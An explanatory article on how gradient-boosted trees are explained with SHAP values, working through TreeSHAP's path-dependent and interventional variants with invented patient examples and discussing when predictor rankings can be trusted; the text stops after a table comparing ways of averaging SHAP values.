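# Gradient-boosted trees with SHAP values: how they explain a regression and how far their predictor rankings can be trusted

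## Boosted trees, Shapley values and the three questions a ranking may answer

Gradient-boosted trees predict an outcome from a table of data in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a household, and the columns hold the outcome and the input variables, or predictors. SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations, break one prediction into a contribution from each predictor. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often fit the trees, compute SHAP values for every case, average the absolute values for each predictor, and publish the predictors ranked from the largest average to the smallest. Whether the top predictors can be read as what drives the disease or the income gap depends on what SHAP values measure.

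### Regression trees and boosting

A regression tree is a set of yes-or-no splits on the predictors ("age above 60?"). Each case follows the splits to an end point, called a leaf, and all cases in a leaf get the same prediction. Friedman (2001), who introduced gradient boosting in *Greedy Function Approximation*, writes a tree as regions $R_1, \dots, R_J$ that do not overlap and together cover every combination of predictor values. Every case in $R_j$ gets the same constant $b_j$ as its prediction. For squared error, the best constant is the average outcome of the training cases in that region.

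One small tree predicts crudely. Boosting adds many of them in sequence:

$$F_t(x) = F_{t-1}(x) + \eta \, h_t(x)$$

Here $F_0$ is the average outcome, $h_t$ is a small tree fitted to the errors of $F_{t-1}$ (the residuals), and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each tree's contribution.

Take four invented people, with income in thousands, a learning rate of 0.5 and trees of a single split:

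| Person | Schooling (years) | Age | Income | $F_0$ | Residual | $F_1$ | Residual | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 32.5 | −12.5 | 27.5 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 30 | 40 | −10 | 32.5 | −2.5 | 37.5 |
| C | 16 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 47.5 | −7.5 | 42.5 |
| D | 16 | 50 | 70 | 40 | +30 | 47.5 | +22.5 | 52.5 |

In round one, the program tries both possible splits on the first column of residuals. Splitting on schooling gives leaf averages of −15 and +15 and a remaining squared error of 500, while splitting on age would leave 1,000. The program therefore splits on schooling and adds half of each leaf average to the prediction. (The prediction for Person C, which was exactly right in $F_0$, is now off by 7.5.) In round two, the program repeats this with the new residuals. It splits on age, which leaves a squared error of 325, compared with 500 for another split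 on schooling. The leaf averages are −10 and +10, and adding half of each gives $F_2$. The total squared error falls from 1,400 to 725 after round one and to 425 after round two.

XGBoost, one of the most widely used software packages, follows this recipe but also penalises large leaf values (Chen and Guestrin, 2016). With a penalty of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the low-schooling leaf in round one would get −30/3 = −10 instead of −30/2 = −15. Chen and Guestrin explain that the learning rate reduces the influence of each tree and leaves room for later trees to improve the model.

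For a binary outcome such as stroke or no stroke, the sum of trees predicts the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the event to the probability of its absence. (Friedman uses half the log-odds, which changes only the scale.) Each new tree fits the difference between the observed 0 or 1 and the current predicted probability, up to a constant factor. A boosted classifier is therefore still a regression, and its trees' outputs add up to log-odds. Log-odds of −3 correspond to a probability of about 5 percent, and −1 to about 27 percent.

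### Why nobody can read the sum

Two one-split trees are easy to read. $F_2$ predicts 15 more for sixteen years of schooling than for ten, and 10 more for age 50 than for age 25. But its prediction for person D is still 17.5 too low, and adding more one-split trees can't fully close that gap, because in these data being older adds 10 for the less schooled and 30 for the more schooled. Trees with two or more levels of splits can fit this interaction, but then the amount schooling adds to the prediction depends on age, so no single number describes it.

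Boosted models are also hard to interpret because of their size. The model in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) predicted a cognitive score for 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study from 200 predictors, using 300 trees of depth up to six and a learning rate of 0.01. Such a model can have 19,200 leaves, and one participant's prediction can pass through 1,800 splits. Tree 180 has no meaning by itself because it corrects the errors left by the previous 179 trees. Listing the splits that a case went through explains a model with one tree quite well, but *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) dismisses this method as unhelpful for ensembles of many trees.

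### The Shapley value

The usual remedy comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. The calculation assumes that the amount every subset of the players would earn is known. If the players join one at a time, each arrival changes the total by an amount that depends on who has already joined. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of joining.

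In symbols, let $N$ be the set of $M$ players and $v(S)$ the amount that a subset $S$ earns. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The weights add up to 1, so the formula is a weighted average.

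Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, what all players earn together minus what the empty group earns.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
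- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Linearity: for two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players and any constants $A$ and $B$, $\phi_i(Av + Bw) = A\phi_i(v) + B\phi_i(w)$.

To see the rule at work on a prediction, let the players be two facts about a patient, a high blood pressure and an age of 75, and let the payoff be a stroke model's output in log-odds. With neither fact known, the output is the average, −3.0. With only the blood pressure known it is −2.4, with only the age −2.0, and with both −1.0. (The numbers are again invented.) If blood pressure comes first it adds 0.6 and age then adds 1.4. If age comes first it adds 1.0, and blood pressure then adds 1.0 as well. Averaging the two orders gives

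$$\phi_{\text{pressure}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 + 1.0) = 0.8, \qquad \phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.4 + 1.0) = 1.2$$

and 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 is exactly the distance from −3.0 to −1.0, as efficiency requires. Together the two facts add 0.4 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and each gets half of that surplus.

Under the null player axiom, a predictor that never changes the output has a Shapley value of zero. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) stresses that the converse does not hold. For example, a predictor that adds 2 when it comes first and subtracts 2 when it comes last has a Shapley value of zero, although it changes the output every time.

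### From games to predictions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave SHAP its name, but earlier methods had already applied Shapley's rule to models. One of them, Shapley regression values, refitted a linear model on every subset of the predictors, which for twenty predictors means over a million fits. Two others, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence, kept one model and averaged its predictions over data values for the predictors they treated as unknown.

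Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods explain a prediction in the same form, $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, where $z'_i$ is 1 if predictor $i$ is known and 0 if it is not. One of them is LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The terms $\phi_0$ and $\phi_i$ must add up to the prediction when all predictors are known (local accuracy). A missing predictor must get a $\phi_i$ of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a predictor's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its $\phi_i$ must not fall (consistency). The theorem assumes a rule, called the value function, for what the model predicts when only some predictors are known, and people have chosen that rule in more than one way.

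The main argument for using SHAP values with trees was their consistency, which means that a predictor never gets less credit when the model is changed to depend on it more. In their paper on tree ensembles, Lundberg and Lee compare two small trees that predict from fever and cough. The second makes the same predictions as the first, except that its prediction is higher when the patient coughs. The standard importance scores in boosting packages give cough less credit in the second tree, even though it matters more there.

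A SHAP value applies to one case. The 0.8 above is for one patient, and someone with low blood pressure would probably get a negative value from the same model. A ranking requires a single number per predictor, most often mean absolute SHAP, which is the average size of the values with their signs dropped. This averaging can hide effects that are large but rare. Suppose that a mutation carried by one person in a hundred adds 2 to the log-odds. Carriers get a SHAP value of 1.98, everyone else gets −0.02, and the average size is about 0.04. A predictor that shifts every prediction by 0.1 up or down ranks above the mutation, even though the mutation matters far more to a doctor treating a carrier. Lundberg and colleagues used individual values to find rare mortality risk factors with large effects.

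### Three questions behind one ranking

Two predictor rankings can differ and both be correct, because their scores can measure different things. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) fit a random forest (another ensemble of trees) to 731 days of bicycle rentals. They score each predictor in two standard ways: by the accuracy lost when its column is shuffled, and by the accuracy lost when the model is refitted without it. Temperature, season, humidity and the days elapsed since the records began are in the top six both times, but in different orders, and neither ranking is wrong.

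For SHAP rankings, three questions are worth keeping apart:

1. Use: which predictors does this fitted model rely on?
2. Information: which predictors tell something about the outcome in the population?
3. Effect: which predictors would change the outcome if somebody altered them?

In a model that predicts stroke, the question of use is whether changing the systolic pressure recorded in the data changes the predicted risk. The data may also include diastolic pressure and a diagnosis of hypertension. These predictors are correlated, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together across patients, so knowing one helps to guess the others. If the first trees split on the diagnosis, they leave smaller residuals for systolic pressure to explain, and it may end up low in that model's ranking. The question of information is whether strokes are more common among patients with higher pressure. The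 question of effect is what happens when a doctor prescribes a drug that lowers the pressure. Patient records alone do not settle that, because people with high blood pressure also differ from others in age, weight and much else.

How much a model relies on education to predict income can differ from how much education affects income. Schooling can raise someone's income by helping them get a better-paid job. But if occupation is already among the predictors, schooling may improve the predictions very little, and the model may hardly use it, even though another year of school could still raise income. Raskutti and colleagues give the pure case, a chain $X \to M \to Y$ in which $X$ affects $Y$ only through $M$. Once $M$ is known, $X$ adds no information about $Y$, yet changing $X$ still changes $Y$. A ranking can also overstate the effect of schooling. Children of richer parents may stay in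 school longer and earn more for other reasons, so schooling would predict income better than its effect on income would justify.

A model's use of a predictor can differ most sharply from the information that predictor carries when one predictor duplicates another. Let $X_1 = X_2$, and let the outcome equal both. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, the functions $f = x_2$ and $f = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ then make identical predictions for every case that can occur. Only the second uses $X_1$, and no amount of data favours one function over the other.

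The question of information divides further into three. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may want to know which are informative on their own, which are necessary for the best prediction given all the rest, or which a particular group of other markers could replace. Their examples show that the answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A noisy copy of a perfect predictor is informative on its own but adds nothing when the original is available. When the outcome is 1 exactly if two independent coin flips differ, neither flip is informative alone, but together they determine the outcome. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no importance score can answer more than one of these questions at a time.

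A SHAP ranking, as normally computed, answers the question of use. Ewald and colleagues note that SHAP summaries depend only on the prediction function, not on the true outcome. In the formula Whitehouse and colleagues give, the result explains the model if the fitted model is inserted, and describes the population if the true average outcome for each combination of predictor values is inserted. Those true averages are unknown and must be estimated. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for importance measures, adds another target between the model and the population. This is the learning procedure, meaning what models of this kind rely on across repeated samples of a given size.

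Sometimes a researcher does want to know which predictors the model uses. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes auditing a model, where the analyst is sceptical and has something to check the model against, from learning about the world through it, where the analyst has to trust it. The audit should be done before the model is used to learn about the world.

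In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used data on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years with a linear model of age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so it got no credit under one choice of value function. Under another it got some, because it correlates with the predictors that were in the model. They call the first choice true to the model and the second true to the data, and argue that the choice should depend on the application. In the same model, higher blood pressure lowered predicted mortality. This describes the fitted model, and a reader who mistook it for the effect of blood pressure on mortality would wrongly conclude that hypertension should go untreated.

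Measuring how much information a predictor carries, rather than how much a model uses it, does not reveal the predictor's effect either. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) defines a Shapley importance for the population, so its target does not depend on the choice of algorithm, but it still warns against interpreting that importance causally.

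Under certain conditions, the answers to the three questions agree, at least about which predictors do not matter. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the true function does not use a predictor if and only if that predictor adds no information to the rest. This result requires that the outcome follows from the predictors without noise, that no predictor is redundant, and that some smoothness conditions hold. They also prove that if chance alone assigned a predictor's values, as in a randomised trial, the predictor has no association with the outcome if and only if it has no effect on it. Neither result covers the order of the predictors that do matter. An ordinary cohort or household survey does not meet these conditions, because its outcomes are noisy, its predictors overlap, and nobody randomly assigned values such as blood pressure or schooling.

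## How TreeSHAP computes the values for an ensemble

With 200 predictors, the Shapley formula sums over about $10^{60}$ subsets for each SHAP value. TreeSHAP is a family of algorithms that use the structure of the trees to get the same result in a manageable number of steps. Its two variants differ in their value function. When a split uses an unknown predictor, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. Interventional TreeSHAP fills in unknown predictors with values from background data, a set of reference cases. When predictors are correlated, the two variants can rank the same two predictors in opposite order, even for a tree with only two splits.

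### A tree for 100 patients

Suppose a tree predicts a risk score from age and creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys work poorly. It splits first on age and then, only for patients over 65, on creatinine. The 100 (invented) training patients fall into four groups:

| Patients | Age | Creatinine | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 65 or under | low | 2 |
| 5 | 65 or under | high | 2 |
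| 30 | over 65 | low | 4 |
| 10 | over 65 | high | 10 |

The tree has three leaves, with values 2, 4 and 10, and the mean prediction is 3.4. For an older patient with high creatinine the prediction is 10, so the SHAP values of age and creatinine must add up to the difference, 6.6. The variants disagree only because age and creatinine are correlated. High creatinine is three times as common among the older patients (10 of 40) as among the younger (5 of 60).

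### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, begin with a slow method, Algorithm 1, for computing a tree's prediction $v(S)$ when only the predictors in a set $S$ are known. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on a known predictor, it follows the patient's branch and keeps the weight unchanged. At a split on an unknown predictor, it follows both branches, multiplying the weight for each by the share of training cases at that split that took it. At each leaf, it multiplies the weight by the leaf's value, and the sum of these products is $v(S)$.

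For the older patient with high creatinine, this gives four numbers:

- Neither known: $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 10) = 3.4$
- Only age known: $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 10 = 5.5$
- Only creatinine known: $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 10 = 5.2$
- Both known: $10$

Averaging over the two orders of joining then gives the SHAP values:

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(5.5 - 3.4) + (10 - 5.2)\bigr] = 3.45$$

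$$\phi_{\text{creatinine}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(5.2 - 3.4) + (10 - 5.5)\bigr] = 3.15$$

Saabas had earlier proposed a shortcut that skips the averaging. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each split with the change in the expected prediction, which here gives age 2.1 and creatinine 4.5. Lundberg and colleagues point out in their paper on TreeExplainer, the software that implements TreeSHAP, that this amounts to using only one order of joining, the order of the splits in the tree. They found that it gives too little credit to splits near the top.

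Algorithm 1 has to run once for every subset of the predictors. With $T$ trees, at most $L$ leaves per tree and $M$ predictors, the running time for one patient is $O(TL2^M)$, so each additional predictor doubles it.

### Why trees can be explained separately

The linearity axiom breaks the problem into small pieces. Because a boosted model adds up its trees, its expected output for any subset of known predictors is a constant plus the sum of the trees' expected outputs. The game for the whole model is a sum of one game per tree, so its Shapley values are sums too:

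$$\phi_i(F) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_i(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is a tree with its leaf values already multiplied by the learning rate. The constant cancels when the values for two subsets are subtracted, so it adds nothing to any predictor's SHAP value. For person D in the previous section's two-tree income model, the schooling tree raises the prediction by 7.5 and the age tree by 5, so the SHAP values are 7.5 for schooling and 5 for age.

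Adding up SHAP values across trees works for a classifier's log-odds but not for its probabilities, which are not sums over trees. TreeExplainer explains the model's raw output by default, which for a boosted classifier is usually the log-odds.

A predictor on which a tree never splits is a null player in that tree's game, so its Shapley value for that tree is zero. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove that dropping null players leaves the other predictors' Shapley values unchanged. They also apply linearity a second time, by treating each tree as a sum of rules, one per leaf. Each rule returns the leaf's value if the case satisfies every condition on the path to that leaf, and zero otherwise. Both variants of TreeSHAP work leaf by leaf and add up the results.

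### EXTEND and UNWIND

In the path-dependent variant, the weight with which a patient reaches a leaf is a product with one factor for each predictor on the path. If predictor $j$ is known, its factor $o_j$ is 1 when the patient meets the path's conditions on it and 0 when not. If it is unknown, its factor $z_j$ is the share of training cases that took that branch. A leaf with value $c$ therefore contributes

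$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S) = c \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

and learning predictor $i$ changes this by $c\,(o_i - z_i)$ times the factors of the other predictors. The leaf's contribution to the SHAP value of $i$ is then

$$c\,(o_i - z_i)\,W_i$$

where $W_i$ is the average product of the other factors over all orders of joining. The remaining task is to find $W_i$ without listing every subset.

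A path with $D$ predictors has $2^D$ subsets but only $D+1$ subset sizes. Shapley's weights depend only on subset size, so Lundberg and colleagues keep one running total of the subsets' products for each size. Their EXTEND step updates these totals whenever the path reaches a new predictor. Adding the predictor to an existing subset multiplies that subset's product by $o$ and increases its size by one, while leaving it out multiplies the product by $z$ and keeps the size the same.

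The UNWIND step reverses EXTEND. At a leaf, it removes one predictor at a time from the totals, and the sum of what remains is that predictor's $W_i$. The algorithm also needs UNWIND when a path splits on the same predictor twice. In that case, the algorithm removes the old entry, multiplies its factors by the new ones and puts the predictor back.

On the path to leaf 10, age has $z = 0.4$, creatinine has $z = 0.25$, and both have $o = 1$. After EXTEND adds age, the totals are 0.2 for the empty set and 0.5 for the set containing age. Adding creatinine changes the totals to 0.033, 0.108 and 0.333 for sizes 0, 1 and 2. These calculations follow the step-by-step version in Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020), *GPUTreeShap*. Unwinding creatinine restores the totals of 0.2 and 0.5, which sum to its $W$ of 0.7. This is the average weight with which the patient reaches the creatinine split. In half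 the orders, age is still unknown when creatinine is added, and the weight is 0.4. In the other half, age is known and the weight is 1.

Doing this for each leaf reproduces the earlier values:

| Leaf value | Contribution to age | Contribution to creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × (0 − 0.6) × 1 = −1.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.375 = 0.90 | 4 × (0 − 0.75) × 0.7 = −2.10 |
| 10 | 10 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.625 = 3.75 | 10 × (1 − 0.25) × 0.7 = 5.25 |
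| Sum | 3.45 | 3.15 |

At each leaf, the algorithm unwinds up to $D$ predictors, and each UNWIND takes up to $D$ steps. Explaining one patient's prediction therefore takes $O(TLD^2)$ steps, where $D$ is now the maximum depth of a tree. For the Alzheimer's model from the previous section, $TLD^2$ is about 690,000, while $TL2^M$ is about $3 \times 10^{64}$. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

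### Interventional TreeSHAP

The interventional variant compares the patient with one background case at a time. For a set $S$ of known predictors, it builds a hybrid with the patient's values for $S$ and the background case's values for the rest, then runs the hybrid through the tree. The resulting Shapley values add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the background case's prediction. Laberge and Pequignot describe this as a way to answer a contrastive question, such as why a model gives person A a higher stroke risk than person B. Averaging the Shapley values over all background cases gives the final SHAP values.

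With the 100 training patients as background data, there are only four different comparisons:

| Background patient | Number | Neither | Age only | Creatinine only | Both | Value for age | Value for creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or under, low | 55 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 65 or under, high | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Over 65, low | 30 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Over 65, high | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

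The middle columns hold the prediction after taking neither value, one value or both values from the patient we are explaining. The averages are

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \frac{55 \times 5 + 5 \times 8}{100} = 3.15, \qquad \phi_{\text{creatinine}} = \frac{55 \times 3 + 30 \times 6}{100} = 3.45$$

Creatinine now comes first.

The algorithm does not build all the hybrids. For a given leaf, some predictors on the path must come from the patient, because only the patient meets the condition. Call their number $a$. Others must come from the background case, and let $n$ be the number of both kinds together. (Where both meet the condition, the predictor doesn't matter, and where neither does, no hybrid can reach the leaf. If one predictor would have to come from both at once, no hybrid can reach it either.) Exactly one combination of these $n$ predictors reaches the leaf, so almost all the terms in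 Shapley's formula are zero. Laberge and Pequignot prove that each predictor that must come from the patient gets

$$+\,c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,(n-a)!}{n!}$$

and each that must come from the background case gets

$$-\,c\,\frac{a!\,(n-a-1)!}{n!}$$

In the comparison with a younger patient who has low creatinine, leaf 2 is reachable only with the background patient's age, so age gets −2. Leaf 4 requires the older age and the low creatinine, so age gets +2 and creatinine −2. Leaf 10 requires both of the explained patient's values, so each gets +5. The sums are 5 for age and 3 for creatinine, as in the table.

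The algorithm finds the reachable leaves by tracing both patients down the tree. When they take the same branch, it follows that branch. When they take different branches, it explores both and records which patient's value each branch requires. If they diverge again on a predictor already recorded, it follows the patient whose value it is already using for that predictor. Each comparison visits each node at most once, so explaining one patient takes $O(TLB)$ time, where $B$ is the number of background cases. Explaining $n$ patients takes $O(TLBn)$ time, and if a researcher uses the whole dataset both as the patients to explain and as the background, the algorithm must compare every pair of patients.

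### Why the order reverses

The two variants differ on only one of the four predictions in the example, the one made when age alone is known. It is 5.5 in the path-dependent variant and 4.9 in the interventional one. Both average over the unknown creatinine, but they use different patients. The path-dependent variant uses the 40 patients who reached the creatinine split, 25 percent of whom have high creatinine. The interventional variant uses all 100, of whom 15 percent do. High creatinine raises the prediction by 6 for an older patient, so the 10-percentage-point difference lowers the interventional prediction by 0.6. Half of that, 0.3, moves from age's SHAP value to creatinine's, so age leads by 0.3 in the path-dependent variant and creatinine leads by 0.3 in the interventional one.

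If 15 of the younger patients, instead of 5, had high creatinine, it would be equally common in both age groups, and both variants would give 5.5. More generally, the two value functions coincide when the predictors are independent (Filom et al., 2023, *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*).

Path-dependent TreeSHAP accounts for the correlation in one direction only. When age is known, it uses the right share of high creatinine among older patients. But when creatinine is known, it still uses the overall 40 percent share of patients over 65, although 10 of the 15 patients with high creatinine are over 65. It therefore estimates an average prediction of 5.2 for those 15, when the actual average is 7.33. So path-dependent values are not conditional SHAP values either, though Lundberg and colleagues designed them to be. The method accounts for the correlation only when the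 tree splits on the known predictor above the unknown one, and that order depends on how the tree was built.

### Two trees, one function

A tree that splits on creatinine first and then on age in both branches can make the same predictions as the tree above. For this tree, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 7.33 when only creatinine is known and 4.9 when only age is. The SHAP values become 2.08 for age and 4.52 for creatinine, compared with 3.45 and 3.15 in the age-first tree. Interventional values stay at 3.15 and 3.45 because they depend only on the predictions.

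Filom and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with their own example. Two predictors, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each range from −1 to 1. The outcome is 2.03 when $X_2$ is negative. When $X_2$ is positive, the outcome is 1 for negative $X_1$ and 2 for positive $X_1$. Two trees model this outcome, one splitting on $X_2$ first and the other on $X_1$ first. For the 27 percent of cases with an outcome of 1, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the predictors differently in the two trees.

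One could reply that the training algorithm picks the better tree, so that only one of the two ever matters. Filom and colleagues chose their numbers to meet this objection: the two possible first splits are almost equally good by the usual criteria, so a small change in the data could produce either tree. The reversal also carries over to the ranking for the whole population. With their numbers, mean absolute SHAP works out as follows:

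| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree with $X_2$ first | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Path-dependent, tree with $X_1$ first | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The interventional values are nearly tied, so this is a reversal between two predictors of similar importance. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives a more drastic example with two predictors, each either low or high. The prediction is 10 when both are low or both are high, and −5 when they differ. In the data, 20 percent of cases are low on both, 60 percent are high on both, and the two mixed groups have 10 percent each. For a case that is low on both, the path-dependent value of the first predictor is +4.25 if the tree splits on it first and −1.25 if the tree splits on the other predictor first. The predictor therefore seems to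 raise the prediction in one tree and lower it in the other, although both trees represent the same function. The interventional value is 1.5 for both trees.

More data doesn't solve the problem. As the sample grows, the shares at each split converge to the true proportions, and Liu and colleagues prove that the value stays at 4.25. In their simulations with two predictors correlated at 0.3, larger samples did not bring the path-dependent values closer to the interventional values for the whole population.

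A boosted model has many trees with different first splits, so some of these distortions may cancel out, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues tuned XGBoost models on 96 real datasets and computed the importance of main effects and interactions, the components that make up SHAP values. For 33 of the datasets, the path-dependent method gave at least one leading component an importance that differed by more than 30 percent from the result with the full background data. Liu and colleagues did not report how many SHAP rankings changed, but differences of that size could easily reorder predictors of similar importance.

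### How much background data is enough

Interventional values depend on the background data but not on the tree's structure. They are averages over the background cases, so selecting those cases at random adds sampling error. Filom and colleagues show that the variance of this error is proportional to $1/B$, where $B$ is the number of background cases, so halving the typical error takes four times as many cases.

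In the age and creatinine tree, the random choice of background cases can change which predictor comes out ahead. Suppose the 100 patients represent a large population, and a researcher draws the background cases from it at random. Depending on the background patient, the value for age minus the value for creatinine is 2, 8, −6 or 0. The average difference is −0.3, with a standard deviation of about 4. With 100 background cases, the standard error is 0.4, which is larger than the average difference, and age wrongly comes out ahead in about one draw in five. With 1,000 cases, that happens in about one draw in a hundred.

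According to Filom and colleagues, the documentation of the shap package recommended 100 to 1,000 background cases. But Liu and colleagues found that the package used no more than 100, and they had to modify its code to use more. In their comparison on 96 datasets, differences exceeded 30 percent in 18 datasets with 50 background cases and in 9 with 100. They suggest computing the results with 100 cases and again with 200 to see whether they closely match.

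Keeping the background small saves time. Liu and colleagues explained a small XGBoost model of 20 trees, using the same cases as background data and as cases to explain. The interventional algorithm took about 5 seconds with 1,000 cases and about 5 minutes with 8,000. The path-dependent algorithm took less than a tenth of a second with 8,000.

### What "exact" means

The SHAP documentation calls TreeSHAP a "fast and exact method". It is exact in that it computes the full Shapley average for its value function. Running it twice on the same model and data gives the same values, and they add up to the prediction. Kernel SHAP samples subsets of predictors, so its values usually vary from run to run.

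But the value function itself may be an approximation. Path-dependent values are exact for a game that depends on the shape of the trees, and they match neither interventional nor conditional SHAP when predictors are correlated. Interventional values are exact for the chosen background cases but only an estimate for the population those cases represent. Conditional SHAP may have no comparable shortcut. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that conditional SHAP is strictly harder to compute than interventional SHAP for ensembles of regression trees and a broad class of predictor distributions, assuming that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe.

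Rounding errors can also grow very large on very long paths. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests several programs on trees up to 100 levels deep. At 100 levels, the sum of the shap package's values differs from the correct total by about a billion. Few applied researchers will run into this, since XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, and Mitchell and colleagues report that strong boosted models almost never go beyond 16.

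### Faster algorithms

Several newer algorithms compute the path-dependent values faster. Mitchell and colleagues treat every path from the top of a tree to a leaf as a separate small problem and solve many of them at once on a graphics processor. They merge repeated splits on a predictor into a single range, which removes one of the uses of UNWIND. Their program ran up to 19 times as fast on one graphics processor as the standard program on two 20-core processors.

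*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reduces the running time per tree from $O(LD^2)$ to $O(LD)$. It represents the totals for the subset sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, so adding a predictor means multiplying by a simple factor and removing it means dividing by that factor. The method adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a split before dividing, so it divides once per branch instead of once per leaf and predictor. However, it is less robust to rounding and had by far the largest errors in the tests with very deep trees.

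Work from 2026 avoids those errors with an integral. Shapley's weights are what results if each of the other predictors is known with probability $t$ and one averages over all $t$ from 0 to 1. For creatinine at leaf 10, this gives

$$W = \int_0^1 \bigl[t \times 1 + (1-t) \times 0.4\bigr]\,dt = 0.7$$

as before. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) uses an integral of this kind, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) and *QuadraSHAP* evaluate such integrals numerically. On large ensembles, QuadraSHAP was 15 to 30 times as fast as the shap package.

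The main advance for interventional values is that running time now grows with the sum of the numbers of background and explained cases, rather than their product. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues passes the background data through each tree once, stores the counts and reuses them for every explained case. On the task with 8,000 cases, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 5 minutes for the standard algorithm. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) achieves the same scaling by representing the trees and the background data as logical formulas, and *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends this method to deeper trees. Researchers can now often use the entire training set as background data, which removes the error from drawing a small sample of it.

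### Which variant the software uses

In SHAP's current documentation, the setting that selects the variant defaults to "auto", and the background data defaults to none. The interventional variant needs background data, so a researcher who passes only the model to TreeExplainer gets path-dependent values. A researcher who also passes background data gets interventional values. Laberge and Pequignot already described this rule in 2022.

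The built-in SHAP functions of XGBoost and LightGBM, another popular boosting package, use the path-dependent variant, according to Liu and colleagues. This variant is also the default in shapiq, a newer Python package, which computes it with the Quadrature-TreeSHAP algorithm. The paper *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* describes the path-dependent variant as the most widely used because it takes little computation, despite its known inconsistency.

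The default TreeSHAP variant in the shap package has changed. Lundberg and colleagues described path-dependent traversal as the default in 2019, and Filom and colleagues described the interventional variant as the default in 2023. A published ranking from "TreeSHAP with default settings" could therefore come from either variant, and readers can't tell which unless the researchers report the software version and the background data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that researchers should always state such assumptions because the values have meaning only relative to them.

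## From individual SHAP values to a ranking of predictors

TreeSHAP returns a table of SHAP values with a row for each case and a column for each predictor. Mean absolute SHAP, which *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) also uses, averages the sizes of the values in a column:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of predictor $j$ for case $i$, and $n$ is the number of cases in the average. Mean squared SHAP replaces $|\phi_{ij}|$ with $\phi_{ij}^2$, which gives large values more weight. The two measures can order predictors differently, as they do for these five invented patients, with SHAP values in log-odds:

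| Patient | Systolic pressure | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
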